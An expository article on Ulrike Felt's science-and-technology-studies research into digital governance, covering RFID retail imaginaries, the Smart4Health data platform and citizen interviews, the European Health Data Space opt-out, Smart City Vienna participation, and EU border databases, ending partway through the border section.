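# Ulrike Felt's research on the governance of digital practices and digital futures

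## Felt's approach and the Vienna research platform

Ulrike Felt is a professor of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and govern science and technology, at the University of Vienna. According to her staff page, the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Ulrike Felt*, she finished a doctorate in theoretical physics in 1983 and then spent five years at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. There she moved from physics to STS, working on a team that studied CERN itself as a scientific, social and political undertaking. In 1988 she joined a new Viennese institute for the study of science under Helga Nowotny, and she has been a professor since 1999. She has studied subjects including nuclear energy, nanotechnology, biomedicine and plastics. In recent years she has turned to digital transformations, including health platforms, the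 "smart city" and the European Union's borders.

In this digital research, Felt studies how visions of the future become part of devices and infrastructures, and what is then expected of the people who live with those visions.

### The platform "Governance of Digital Practices"

From 2020 to 2024 Felt took part in a research platform at the University of Vienna that brought together political science, law, STS and operations research (the mathematics of planning and decisions). The university's *Governance of Digital Practices* lists the political scientist Barbara Prainsack as head, Nikolaus Forgó from the law faculty as deputy, and Felt as one of four other members from the Faculty of Social Sciences.

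The research platform Governance of Digital Practices defined digital practices on its website as every social, political, scientific or economic practice that creates, uses or modifies digital technology. This definition is broad enough to include both a hospital buying software and a patient typing a blood pressure reading into a phone. The programme centred on how law, policy and other forces shape digital practices, and how these practices in turn govern people, places and populations. Data protection law, for example, governs a health app, and the app governs its users if they must record their meals and sleep before they can get any advice from it. Most of Felt's own digital case studies deal with this governing through technology.

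The platform's members wanted to improve governance as well as analyse it, above all where digital practices lead to exclusion or discrimination. Some of their working questions, listed on the Governance of Digital Practices home page, were how current ideas about data governance affect the distribution of power and resources, whether open data can do much about global imbalances in scientific research capacity, and whether existing legislation is fit to govern digital health platforms.

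Doctoral researchers did much of this work. Felt and Prainsack supervised Rasmus Kvaal Wardemann's project on knowledge-intensive human work in the age of digital transformation. Alice Vadrot and Immanuel Bomze supervised Paul Dunshirn's on governing common resources through digital platforms, and Forgó and Prainsack supervised Elisabeth Steindl's on digital health care and privacy. The three projects covered digital mental health care, data-intensive research in marine biology and the FAIR principles, a standard under which scientists make their data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Felt did not supervise the three other doctoral researchers affiliated with the platform, who worked on the ethics of computational social science, on digital education and on health platforms.

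The co-supervised doctorate is therefore the only project on the platform's list that names Felt. Her best-known digital studies overlap with the platform in subject and partly in time, but had other funding. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme funded Smart4Health, the European health data project, and the European Research Council funds Innovation Residues, which has accounted for most of her research since 2023.

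### The shared concepts

Felt's digital studies share a small vocabulary, much of it from other STS scholars. The central term is the *sociotechnical imaginary*, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined in 2009. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, traces how it changed. The 2009 version concerned nations and how their scientific projects fit their idea of themselves. In a 2015 book, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared ideas of a good social order that science and technology can bring about and that will in turn support more science and technology.

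The definition excludes a plan that only one engineer believes in, because it is not collectively held, and a fashion that leaves behind no law, budget or agency, because it has no institutional stability. Performance means that people repeat the vision in public, in speeches, exhibitions or films. A government that treats nuclear power as the mark of a modern nation, and builds ministries and reactors on that belief, is acting on a sociotechnical imaginary. Felt has used the concept from early on. The publication list in Academia Europaea's *Ulrike Felt* includes her chapter for the 2015 book, on keeping technologies out and Austria's technopolitical identity.

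*Script* is a narrower term, which the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich used in 1992 for the roles and actions that designers build into a technical object. Designers imagine a user and a setting, and shape the object so that it works best, or only, if the real user behaves like the imagined one. For example, some self-service tills stop until the customer has put each item in the bagging area. Users can resist, adapt or refuse a script, so nobody can predict from the design alone what will happen in practice.

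The term *geography of responsibility* also comes from Akrich and refers to the way a technology distributes duties and possible blame among people, organisations and devices. For example, an electricity meter that transmits its own readings takes over the meter reader's duty and leaves the household to notice when a reading is wrong.

*Infrastructuring* is the continuing work of imagining, building, adapting and using an infrastructure, as opposed to the finished product. For as long as an electronic patient record exists, for example, clinics change its forms, programmers repair it and patients find ways around it. This matters to Felt because decisions about who counts as a user, and what users must do, keep coming up long after the launch.

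*Collateral futures* is Felt's own term for the unintended futures that people produce while they pursue a desired one. She was using it in German, as "Kollaterale Zukünfte", by 2013. In *Residues that matter* (Felt, 2025), she connects these futures with the material and other traces that innovations leave behind, and proposes to judge innovation by them instead of by its promises. For example, a policy that promotes digital technology to help the climate creates a collateral future when it brings a region new data centres that use a lot of electricity. Her current team makes a similar point in CORDIS's *Innovation Residues*, a progress report for the European Commission, where they write that talk of a joint green and digital transformation can hide the environmental damage of the digital part.

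### RFID tags in a clothing shop

Felt's study of radio frequency identification (RFID) applies several of these concepts to a small object. An RFID tag is a chip that identifies a thing by radio. The passive kind costs a few cents and draws its power from the reader's signal. It sends back a unique number, which a database links to a particular garment, the route it has travelled and its place in the shop. Clothing companies hide the tags in price labels or beside the washing instructions. Manufacturers sold about 10 billion of them in 2017.

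The privacy problem comes from the same mechanism. Paying with a credit or loyalty card makes it possible to link the customer's name to the number. The tag stays in the garment after it leaves the shop, and other readers can still detect it. Without access to the shop's database, they cannot identify the garment, but they can recognise its number when it passes again. With enough readers, these detections form a record of where the garment and its wearer have been.

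The study grew out of REFlex, an engineering project in which a consortium led by Holger Arthaber of TU Vienna tried to locate passive tags more precisely and over greater distances. Felt and Öchsner described this connection at a conference in Vienna (*Reordering the “World of Things”?*, 2015). For the full article, *Reordering the “World of Things”* (2018), they analysed a single promotional film rather than observing shops or interviewing staff. The software company Detego had released the film, which runs 3 minutes and 14 seconds, in 2015 to sell RFID systems to fashion retailers. They reasoned that a seller has to show buyers a future worth paying for, so the film would reveal values that a technical manual leaves unstated.

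They went through its 56 takes with a video analysis program and wrote a protocol of what the actors do and what the camera does. They then grouped the takes into "moves", units of action that have consequences for what follows. They also analyzed sounds, since nobody on screen speaks except to call out a number. This produced ten sequences, which they condensed into four moments of ordering.

In the film, people play the clothes. In the first moment they lie asleep in a heap, and a caption asks retailers whether they are fed up with the chaos on their shop floor. The camera stays low and close, so the viewer cannot see the whole room. Then it rises, and lines divide the floor into a back room, a shop window, a sales floor and a "relocation station", where the tag reader is. In the second moment the sleepers receive tags, open their eyes and begin to walk to their places like puppets. Three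 who have no tag yet appear as transparent, motionless figures. In the third moment, counters on the screen sort the people-items into expected, unexpected and missing, a sonar sound sweeps the room, and misplaced items go where they belong. Identical twins, whom a shop assistant might confuse, walk off in different directions. At the end, four of the people-items pass the till and step out into the sunshine, relaxed, while those left inside look after them with what Felt and Öchsner take for envy.

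The film promises a future that Felt and Öchsner call perfect sociotechnical efficiency. In this future, every item has a standard identity and a proper place at every moment, and the system effortlessly detects and corrects any departure from the plan. Manual work appears only as a burden that technology will remove. They object that somebody still has to carry, fold and hang the clothes. The film shows no workers except for one hand that attaches a tag.

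In this picture, responsibility for deciding where things belong and spotting whatever is out of place passes from staff to the infrastructure. Viewers never learn what rule the algorithm uses to assign places, so they have nothing to question. In a real shop, the system would work only if employees followed its instructions. The retailer has duties only inside the shop, where it must respect workers' rights and give customers some information, often rather vague. Once customers leave, the film gives nobody any duty. Felt and Öchsner emphasise that the system switches off the anti-theft alarm at the till but leaves the tag in the garment, which the film stages as liberation. They conclude that a responsible discussion of RFID must also cover what happens outside the shop.

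They also describe standard-setting more generally as doing ethics by other means. When a company fixes the categories "expected", "unexpected" and "missing", this seemingly technical choice also settles how a shop ought to run and whose view of order counts.

The reading of the film is careful, and the film's ending supports the argument about the shop door. It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond the film. An advertisement is good evidence of what a seller wanted retailers to wish for, but it cannot show that retailers came to wish for it. Nor can it show how staff dealt with the script, which is the half of Akrich's idea that depends on watching users. Felt and Öchsner also infer from how the technology works that customers could be tracked outside the shop, but they document no case of it. An imaginary has to be collective and stable, so a single company's film cannot meet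 the definition by itself. They mostly treat the film as an effort to help establish an imaginary, though in their conclusions they write more freely of "the" imaginary of RFID.

### Who produces imaginaries

The film came from a company, which matters for a dispute about the concept of imaginaries. In *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, the introduction to a special issue of *New Media & Society*, Mager and Katzenbach (2021) accept that imaginaries are collective and backed by institutions, but object to the idea of a single, linear vision that a state puts into effect. They argue that imaginaries are multiple, contested and commodified, and that technology companies increasingly dominate them. In their account, these companies take over the imagining of future society and, through their rhetoric, products and business models, also absorb part of public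 institutions' ability to govern it.

Jasanoff had partly addressed this objection by 2015. Hendriks and colleagues point out that her redefinition extended the concept beyond nation-states to corporations, social movements and professional societies. The objection therefore applies more to the 2009 definition, and perhaps to how researchers have tended to use the concept, than to the current definition. Energy is the most common topic in the articles they reviewed, and nuclear power the most common energy source. Governments play a large role in that field, so the choice of cases may have made imaginaries seem more state-led than they are. The same review found a group of studies that trace how visions from digital entrepreneurs and the business world enter education. This fits what Mager and Katzenbach describe, but it doesn't establish whether companies now dominate in general.

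The RFID study, which appeared more than two years before the objection, partly answers it, because the imaginary it examines comes from a firm that is selling the future it describes. The study offers little on the other two points, that imaginaries are multiple and contested. Felt and Öchsner cite scholars who warn about privacy, and they say that shop workers and customers may have different ideas from the designers. But no rival vision appears in their material, because a seller has no reason to put one in its advertisement. No regulator appears in it either, so the study cannot show whether companies are taking over public tasks.

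This limit comes more from the material than from the approach. *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society* (2026), an article on Swedish eldercare, treats imaginaries as multiple and contested as well as collective and shared, which the 2015 definition does not rule out. But to find out how imaginaries are contested, a researcher has to hear from the people for whom the designers wrote the script.

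## A European health data platform and its citizens

Between 2019 and 2023, Felt and her colleagues spoke with such people as part of the Horizon 2020 project Smart4Health, while engineers were still building the technology. Partners from seven European countries and the United States developed a prototype platform on which citizens could collect and store their health data and share them with doctors or relatives. Users could add test results, medical images, medication lists and readings from their own devices, such as heart rate from a smartwatch. They could also choose to provide the data for medical research.

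Felt worked for the project she was studying. Her team ran its co-creation, in which future users help design a technology during its development. The team asked citizens and health professionals what they needed or feared, and turned the answers into requirements for the developers.

### The citizen in the plans

In 2018, the European Commission declared that digital tools would relieve health systems under pressure from ageing populations, chronic disease and staff shortages (Felt, Öchsner and Rae, 2020, *The Making of Digital Health*). People would stay healthy for longer, care would move out of hospitals, and researchers would get more data. Smart4Health's planners adopted this vision. With a complete record, a citizen could get better care anywhere in Europe, an emergency dataset could inform doctors when the patient could not speak, and pooled data could lead to personalised treatments.

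Felt and her co-authors accept that medicine needs health data, but they doubt that the promised benefits will follow as easily as the policy documents suggest. A new platform has to fit each country's existing record systems, insurance rules and habits, and it inherits the gaps in those records. Besides technical interoperability, which lets two systems exchange a file, it needs what they call socio-cultural interoperability, a fit with the different ways in which Europeans organise and use care. A platform that exchanges files correctly still fails in a country where doctors have no time to open them.

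The planners imagined their user as "the" EU citizen. But developers who design for everybody must still choose languages and decide how much a user already knows, and they often rely on their own experience, which Akrich calls "I-methodology". Such choices become part of the platform's script. Smart4Health deliberately excluded minors, offered the prototype in a limited number of languages and assumed a basic familiarity with digital platforms that some older people lack. In practice, "the" EU citizen was an adult who spoke one of those languages and was used to managing things online. Doctors and nurses could also be overlooked, although the platform would be of little use without them.

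The project proposal included two invented testimonials from this citizen: "I am supported in managing my own health" and "I can help others by donating data". Felt and colleagues point to the work that both testimonials leave out. Somebody has to gather the records, notice what is missing, and decide which doctor, relative or researcher may see what, and keep doing all this for years. Citizens would also have to learn how to read the data. An electronic health record mainly documents a person's dealings with the health system, so a seriously ill person who avoids doctors can have a nearly empty record.

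If patients take over the work of maintaining their records, responsibility may shift to them too, in what would be a new geography of responsibility. They may get the blame when a doctor overlooks an allergy that nobody entered. Felt and colleagues also warn of collateral futures in which documenting one's health becomes a heavy burden and people with little time or digital skill fall further behind.

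They wrote the chapter near the beginning of the project, drawing on its plans and other people's research. The chapter therefore gives reasons to expect trouble, but no evidence yet that citizens would see the matter the same way.

### What citizens asked for

That evidence came two years later, when Felt, Öchsner and Rae analysed nine group discussions and 49 interviews in *Citizens in Search for a Place in the Digital Health Data Space* (2022). Citizens took part in eight of the groups and 27 of the interviews, and nine of those interviews were prototype tests. The ninth group consisted of physiotherapists. The other 22 interviews, with nine doctors, nine researchers and four nurses, served mainly to put the citizens' answers in context. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and group discussions two to four hours.

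"Digital health" is too abstract for most people to say much about, so the team broke it down into situations where a user has to act or decide, such as registering, sharing data with a doctor, providing data for research or deleting data. This let participants draw on what they already did in daily life. The researchers coded the transcripts by first staying close to the wording and then grouping the most significant codes into broader themes.

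Participants generally welcomed the idea of the platform. They liked being able to look up their results on a phone, and hoped that a Europe-wide effort would end the patchwork of national systems. Support was weaker among some, who simply thought that digitisation was coming anyway.

Many participants compared the platform to online banking. They thought banks had good security and that the developers should copy it, for instance with an automatic logout. One participant fully trusted a banking app and could imagine trusting a health app in the same way. Felt and colleagues infer that people bring their good and bad experiences with other digital services to a health platform. The comparison with banking is only partly reassuring, though, because nobody can undo the leak of a diagnosis in the way a bank can refund stolen money.

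Participants worried about who would have access to their data, and no single security feature could settle that worry. They wanted to know who ran and funded the platform, and who would answer for it if something went wrong. Some wanted to keep insurers and pharmaceutical companies out. Participants trusted public institutions more, and preferred servers in their own country or "at least Europe". Before signing up, they also wanted to know how they could leave and whether all their data would then be deleted. One participant remarked that everyone talks about collecting and storing data and almost nobody talks about deleting them.

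Managing a health record is also unpaid work, and several participants did not see why they should do it. They said it would give medical tasks to untrained people and might tempt some to treat themselves. One called this outsourcing "a declaration of bankruptcy of the medical system". They would rather have the platform upload and sort records automatically, with medical staff checking the result. Others pointed out that the people with the most illness data are often old and may find such a platform hardest to use, and one asked how healthy a person has to be to do this work.

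Felt and colleagues draw four preconditions from these conversations:

- Transparency and trust: citizens can see who is involved, where their data go and how to withdraw them.
- Data infrastructure literacy: citizens understand the system that produces and moves the data as well as the data themselves, and its builders take on the job of explaining it.
- Digital justice: developers pay attention to people who cannot or will not take part, and to countries with weaker support structures.
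- A clear distribution of responsibility: everyone knows who has to do what, and the platform does not shift duties from the collective to individuals.

These preconditions can conflict. Several participants wanted to be told about every use of their data, but each notice would give them more to read and decide. Giving individuals more control can easily create more data work for them, unless somebody trustworthy takes over most of it.

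Felt and colleagues admit that their sample has limits. They mainly spoke to people with some digital skills and the time to take part, and some participants had a connection to the project's medical activities. All were willing to think about digital health. The study can show which concerns exist and how people justify them, but not how common they are in any country. The bias probably makes the practical obstacles look smaller than they are. It could also make worries about control look larger, since few people discuss what happens to their data for hours.

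### Criticism from inside the project

The developers worked from user requirements, short sentences describing who wanted to do what on the platform and why. Wishes for a particular function fitted this form, and the technical partners scheduled them, ranked them or rejected them for technical reasons. Nobody was clearly responsible for wishes that concerned the wider system, such as doctors having the time to use the platform, and the technical partners routinely assigned these to somebody else.

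Time pressure further limited what could be changed. Developers said they were open to whatever users needed, but the project had already committed to existing software components. They also had to start with some group of users, and starting with confident, digitally skilled ones meant that everyone else would later look like an exception. By then a change could be "too late" or "out of scope". In response, Felt's team used a shared table to track each requirement from its wording to its implementation or rejection. The partners had to record a refusal as a decision and give reasons for it, although the table could not force them to build anything.

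The researchers also counted leaving as a form of criticism. At a company that took part, some employees had no smartphone or no email address of their own. In some families only the husband had one, which discouraged many women from registering. One woman gave up after too many steps and an error message. Felt's team took such cases as information about the platform, which required equipment, time and independence that not everybody has, whereas a developer might blame poor skills and recommend training. Citizens who stayed also had doubts about whether the platform empowered them. Some said they would hardly share data with a doctor who had no time for the platform, so their new control depended on doctors, whom they could not control.

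The EU's funding calls described health systems in danger and large amounts of health data going to waste, and presented digital tools as the solution. They promised to empower citizens, but only one of the calls that the team examined defined the word, largely as managing one's own health and becoming more health-literate. The partners had promised a platform, so the team could not use co-creation to reconsider whether to build one. The Vienna researchers concluded that such a process can turn citizens into collaborators in a system that disadvantages some of them.

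So social scientists in this position can change features and document what the others decline to change. They also see things that outsiders would miss, such as the moment a wish becomes "out of scope". But this account comes from the people who ran the co-creation, and there is no matching account from the developers, who may have had good reasons for some refusals.

### Providing data for research

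Smart4Health let users decide whether to share their data with researchers. In *Should I provide my health data for research?*, Oechsner, Rae and Felt (2025) examined how citizens weigh this choice. They found that citizens' visions, positions and decisions change over time, and that people do not simply judge a health data infrastructure as worth supporting or not. Willingness to share depends on repeated assessments, influenced by uncertainty about future uses and by what Felt and her co-authors call "mediated reciprocity" and "relational transparency".

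The first phrase suggests an exchange in which giver and beneficiary never meet, so institutions have to pass on whatever is given in return. Suppose a patient with diabetes lets a university use years of blood sugar readings. Any benefit, perhaps a better treatment, reaches other patients through researchers, companies and insurers, and the patient may think the exchange unfair if one of these intermediaries keeps most of the gain. On a plain reading, relational transparency means showing people their relationship to those who use their data. A general privacy notice does not do this, but a message that a named hospital has used your scans for a study of back pain would come closer. Some participants in 2022 asked for something similar: to know of every use of their data and its purpose.

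If willingness changes in this way, a ticked box records only a person's view on that day. Oechsner and colleagues conclude that whoever runs such an infrastructure must keep earning support through both its design and its governance.

Uncertainty about future uses is hard to remove, because material is sometimes kept for uses that nobody can yet foresee. *On samples, data, and their mobility in biobanking* (Metzler, Ferent and Felt, 2023) examines five hospital-based biobanks in Austria, which collect tissue and body fluids for research. Staff could in theory analyse each sample immediately and keep only the results. But according to Karl Landsteiner University's *Biobanking* (2023), a summary of the study, many of those interviewed valued the samples because they had not yet been turned into data, so later researchers could apply methods that don't exist today. Nobody can tell patients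 in advance what such studies will be about. Data work also falls on hospital staff as well as citizens. Clinicians have to inform patients and obtain their consent, and staff must link each sample to clinical data and document details such as the time before storage. Much of this work stays invisible and earns little recognition.

### The European Health Data Space

While Smart4Health was testing its prototype, the EU was preparing a law on the same subject, *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The summary in the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* distinguishes primary from secondary use of health data. Primary use is for a person's own health care, and here the law aims to give people better access to their records and more control over them. Secondary use covers research, innovation, policy-making, official statistics and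 several other purposes that the legislators consider beneficial to society. For secondary use, researchers and others apply to a national health data access body, which is responsible for secure access. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, and SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health ministry body, lists further stages in March 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035.

Under the EHDS, citizens have a right to opt out of the secondary use of their data, and those who do nothing are included. In Smart4Health, by contrast, data reached researchers only if the citizen decided to provide them. Contributing no longer takes any effort, which answers part of the complaint about data work, but citizens now have to make an effort to refuse. The people Felt and colleagues worried about, those with little time or digital skill, may therefore be the least able to do so.

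National law determines how the opt-out works. BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS regulation* (2025), a position paper from the viewpoint of patient representatives, calls for a harmonised approach. Health authorities and research bodies from several countries then published TEHDAS2's *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (June 2026). Clear information will matter at least as much as procedure. In its flyer on the new law, SPMS writes that citizens' data may serve research "with their consent", which describes an opt-in. If a public body can describe the rule this way, many citizens will probably misunderstand it too.

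There is still a strong case for wide reuse. The European Patients' Forum, commenting on the original proposal, expected quicker and better-informed treatment, fewer unnecessary tests and new research from records, clinical trials, genetic data and public registries. A rare side effect may only show up among millions of patients. People who withhold their data may also differ from those who share it, and the results will then fit some groups badly. Felt and colleagues themselves warn that the absence of some people from digital health systems can bias research. Here an opt-out has an advantage over Smart4Health's voluntary donation, because it also includes people who would never have registered on a platform.

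Industry went further and objected to the opt-out itself. Citeline's *Pharma Industry Stresses Importance Of Getting EU Health Data Opt-Out Right* quotes a warning from EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, that the opt-out could become "extremely burdensome" for sponsors of clinical trials. EFPIA's members gain from easy access to data, but applying different national rules to one study is a real practical problem. That problem does not justify denying people a way to refuse. The Smart4Health interviews suggest that a visible way to leave is one of the things that make people willing to join.

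More data do not automatically mean better knowledge. Marent's (2026) handbook introduction in *Digital Health and Society* summarises Klaus Hoeyer's work on Danish mortality statistics, which changed radically when more health professionals began to code death certificates. The shift was due more to changes in coding than to changes in the causes of death. Researchers in another country could easily miss this, and the EHDS will give them a great deal of data from places whose recording habits they don't know.

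The handbook also contains a chapter by Elisa Lievevrouw and Felt on how EU health policy imagines citizens. According to Marent, they find that policy documents address Europeans as "citizen-patients", who are always at risk of falling ill and are a cost to strained health systems. This picture justifies prevention and constant data collection, even from healthy people. Felt, Gugglberger and Mager had used the term "citizen-patient" before the EHDS, in *Shaping the future e-patient*, a study of EU policy and Austrian media documents. The new chapter adds an argument about power between governments. Health remains largely a national responsibility, but Lievevrouw and Felt argue that no member state can now digitise its health care without following EU standards. The opt-out is a slight exception, because national law still shapes how people can refuse.

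### Data solidarity

Barbara Prainsack, who headed the Vienna research platform, criticises the EHDS on different grounds. In an interview, ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), she accepts individual consent as an important safeguard but says that it does not change the imbalance of power between patients and companies. Her alternative, data solidarity, treats health data as both personal and a collective resource, since much of their value arises only when someone combines and compares them.

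It has three parts. Authorities should make uses with a high public value easier, by reducing bureaucracy or providing funding. They should prohibit harmful uses, and people who suffer harm should get support even if nobody broke a law. Companies that profit from health data should return some of the gain, for example through licence fees or levies that pay for public health care. Prainsack judges data by their use rather than their type, because even restaurant bookings can help profile a person. Her group developed an online tool, PLUTO, for assessing the public value of a particular use. She would like the EU to require such an assessment for every secondary use under the EHDS, with citizens' representatives involved in the oversight.

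Data solidarity is Prainsack's proposal, not Felt's, but it addresses several of the problems that Smart4Health's participants raised. Data users would have to justify themselves, so citizens would have fewer decisions to make alone. A levy would also make reciprocity concrete, because a return to the public would no longer depend on a company's goodwill.

A test of public value would not satisfy all the participants. Some wanted to keep pharmaceutical companies away from their data whatever the purpose, whereas such a test could well approve a company's search for a badly needed drug. Somebody also has to decide what counts as public value, and a patient may disagree with a committee as much as with a company. Prainsack intends collective oversight to complement individual rights, so a right to refuse can remain. Neither the interviews nor an assessment tool can settle how far a public benefit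 may outweigh such a refusal, because that is a political question.

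## Smart City Vienna and the European Union's digital borders

Felt has studied Vienna's smart-city programme with Pouya Sepehr and the EU's border databases with Paul Trauttmansdorff, both doctoral researchers from her department. In each case, a public authority describes a digital future and organises its present work around it. EU law lets patients keep their health data out of research, but residents have no such right when their city reorganises around digital technology, and visitors from outside the EU must give their fingerprints to enter.

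### The future in Vienna's documents

The City of Vienna adopted its first smart-city strategy, which looked ahead to 2050, in 2014 and revised it in 2019 to include the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The strategy has three aims: a high quality of life for everyone, careful use of resources, and innovation. Sepehr's doctoral thesis, *Urban (Dis)articulations in Assembling Smart City Vienna* (2023), which Felt supervised, brings together three studies of the programme, two of them written with Felt.

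For their earlier joint article, *Urban Imaginaries as Tacit Governing Devices* (2023), Sepehr and Felt coded policy documents from 2014 to 2019. These included both versions of the strategy, the city's development plan, its website, and papers from two EU-funded projects in which Vienna took part. They also attended presentations and had some conversations with people involved, but did not conduct a series of interviews.

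This material contains three stories about the smart city. The first connects it to Vienna's past. Officials writing about 2050 repeatedly refer to "Red Vienna", the interwar years when a socialist city government built more than 60,000 homes for almost 200,000 people, and they present digital technology as the next step in the same effort. The second is that the city must become more sustainable by using smart technology to reduce its energy use. In the third, innovation is good in itself, since it protects what the Viennese value and also attracts researchers, start-ups and investment. Sepehr and Felt call the combined vision a sociotechnical imaginary of preservation and enhancement, in which Vienna changes a great deal in order to stay as pleasant as it is.

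### Governing by vision

A vision governs earlier than a rule does, by shaping what officials think is worth doing at all. It is also harder to object to, because there is no specific provision to cite. Sepehr and Felt call this *tacit governing* and suggest several ways in which it happens.

The vision presents becoming smart as the way to make the city sustainable. Once officials agree on this, a department asking for money has a good reason to propose sensors, and one that proposes only planting trees may have to justify its choice. The vision is also easier to support because the documents don't clearly define "quality of life". Hardly anybody can be against it, and people can use it to justify very different projects.

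Indicators make the vision more binding. One of the two EU projects, CITYkeys, developed performance indicators that let smart cities measure their progress and compare themselves with others. But whoever chooses the indicators also decides what a good smart city is, and social effects that are hard to count may be overlooked. Finally, residents have a role in the vision. The 2019 strategy states that the climate target requires new technology and "changes in behaviour", and that the public should show "forward-looking consumer behaviour". Residents have no legal duty to behave this way, but planners who expect them to can design a city that works best for people who comply, much as designers write a script into a device.

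Sepehr and Felt found hardly any residents' voices in the documents. The city's policymakers praise participation but assume that they already know what residents need. Sepehr and Felt see a link to the interwar socialists, who hoped to create "new humans". They call for "responsible imagineering", which means involving more people while the city is still imagining its future, before anyone installs anything.

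Like the RFID film, the city's documents show what their makers wanted, but they are much weaker evidence that the vision influenced decisions. Testing that would require following a budget or a project through the administration to find out whether officials would have decided differently without the strategy. Sepehr's thesis offers one hint of influence, in that higher-level managers often repeated the policy documents' rhetoric in conversation. They at least knew of the vision, although managers may also stick to the official line when a researcher is asking.

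Two further conclusions go beyond the documents. The near absence of residents' voices from a strategy does not prove that nobody consulted them, and according to its own text, the 2019 version came out of a collective design process. Sepehr and Felt also conclude that vague talk of Viennese values lets "digital capitalism" take over, but their material shows that the city cares about rankings and investors, not that companies decide what Vienna builds.

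### Three invitations to take part

Felt and Sepehr's other joint article, *Infrastructuring citizenry in Smart City Vienna* (2024), compares the city's promises of participation with what happened when the city invited people to take part. The manuscript they submitted, which is part of Sepehr's thesis, covers three projects and draws on policy documents, visits to public events and eight interviews with policymakers and the staff responsible for participation.

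The SIMmobile was a caravan that toured Simmering, a district of Vienna with more than 100,000 people and the city's lowest share of university graduates. It belonged to Smarter Together, an EU-funded project, and was meant to go where people already were. One member of staff compared it to a *Würstelstand*, the sausage stand where the Viennese discuss public affairs over a drink. More than 3,500 people visited. Children were an important audience, and the project reported that games had made them "the real Smart City ambassadors". Adults were harder to reach, and at one event five experts waited while only three residents came. People were surprised that anybody from the city wanted to talk to them outside an election campaign. In its final report, Smarter Together calls the caravan "a lively grassroot dialogue with the people". Felt and Sepehr saw mostly information and publicity for plans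 that the project had already fixed, with citizens invited as learners.

In a subsidised housing complex with over 1,000 tenants, the same project sought customers for shared electric cars at one euro an hour. Many households already had two cars, and some tenants were angry about the offer. A staff member said this was because tenants didn't understand car-sharing and distrusted the city and elites. Felt and Sepehr give a simpler explanation, that the cars solved a problem the tenants did not have. Tenants saw electric cars as something for the wealthy. Few used them, and some of those who did used them in place of public transport, which does little for the climate.

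A project partner gave a more favourable account of what is probably the same scheme in Wohnungswirtschaft heute's *Zusammen die Smart City intelligenter machen* (2020). There, an active group of tenants looks after the cars and offered to run errands with them during the pandemic. Both accounts can be true, since a small group may have made good use of the cars while most of their neighbours ignored them. But looking after the cars is different from deciding whether the building needs them.

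The third project was the city's Digital Agenda 2025, a plan for its digital services. People could submit ideas on an online platform, experts grouped them into a draft, and participants then commented and voted. About 867 people took part, leaving 320 comments and 1,303 votes, and the three most popular ideas won a grant. Staff were proud of this process because two experts in the office had written the previous agenda. But they had recruited mainly by emailing companies and people who had worked with them before, along with posters and a notice on the website. The questions on the platform were also based on the assumption that digital technology was the answer. This approach suited people who were already interested and skilled, though they had more influence on the result than visitors to the caravan did.

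These projects fall short of a standard that comes largely from the city's own documents. The Digital Agenda includes the principle "Technology follows people, and not people follow technology." A 2012 manual advised city staff to make clear from the start what was open to decision. In its 2019 strategy, the city admitted that it had plenty of experience with informing and consulting people but much less with letting them decide, and it promised special attention to groups who rarely take part. A city employee nevertheless described the typical participants as "the usual suspects", mostly middle-aged and older white men.

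Felt and Sepehr blame the project format for part of this gap. A funded project has a deadline and set deliverables, so residents have a short period to comment on a choice somebody else has framed. Felt and Sepehr want participation to begin earlier and last longer, so that residents can also help define the problem. In 2022 the city refocused its strategy on climate under the title "Smart Climate City" and again asked for help in giving hard-to-reach groups a say, which the three projects had not shown how to do.

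The study's weakness is that its interviews were with officials, so its account of what tenants thought of the cars comes largely from people who worked on the project. This is awkward in an article about who gets a voice, and the Smart4Health research, with its many citizen interviews, has stronger evidence of what citizens thought. But the attendance figures, the way staff sent out invitations and the wording of the questions do not depend on residents' testimony, and they support the main finding that the city had settled most of the design before it asked anyone.

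### The databases at Europe's borders

The Schengen area lets people travel between its member countries largely without border checks, so the EU concentrates on its outer borders and relies on large central databases. Trauttmansdorff and Felt (2021), in *Between Infrastructural Experimentation and Collective Imagination*, list six of them, three of which were still under development when they wrote:

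- The Schengen Information System, the oldest, through which police, customs and border authorities exchange information.
- Eurodac, which stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers.
- The Visa Information System, which stores and checks the biometric data of visa applicants.
- The Entry/Exit System (EES), which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU each time they come and go.
- ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa.
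- ECRIS-TCN, which concerns the criminal records of non-EU nationals.

An EU agency called eu-LISA, legally established in 2011, develops and runs these systems. The agency was a compromise between the European Commission, which wanted central databases, and member states, which feared that the Commission would gain power over migration policy. Both now sit on its management board, and one national representative told Trauttmansdorff and Felt that the data belonged to the member states and that "this is our agency". In 2019 the EU passed laws on *interoperability*, the official term for connecting the databases, which it had previously kept separate because of data protection principles.

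The study is based on fieldwork between 2018 and 2020. The material includes documents, observations at the agency's conferences and industry meetings, and more than thirty interviews and informal conversations, mostly with European and national officials.

At these events, senior officials described an unstoppable "digital transformation" of the borders. One speaker told an industry audience that they were starting this journey "whether you want it or not". A slide showed the change as a blue arrow running from the physical to the virtual, leaving out the queues, the barriers and the people waiting. Officials also spoke of crisis, and one cited immigration and war around the Mediterranean as proof that Europe needed the systems. Trauttmansdorff and Felt argue that the agency acted as a vanguard, a small group promoting a vision that others had yet to accept, and that its meetings helped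 spread this vision. National officials, technicians and companies learned to talk about borders in the same terms at these meetings.

### How the experiments helped

The agency's technical trials and its vision supported each other, most clearly in the Smart Borders pilot of 2015. The Commission had proposed to register the biometric data of all non-EU visitors, and opponents, especially in the European Parliament, called the plan disproportionate, ineffective and expensive. The agency and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers then tested combinations of fingerprints, face images and iris scans at eighteen border crossings in twelve countries. The agency concluded that such a system was feasible.

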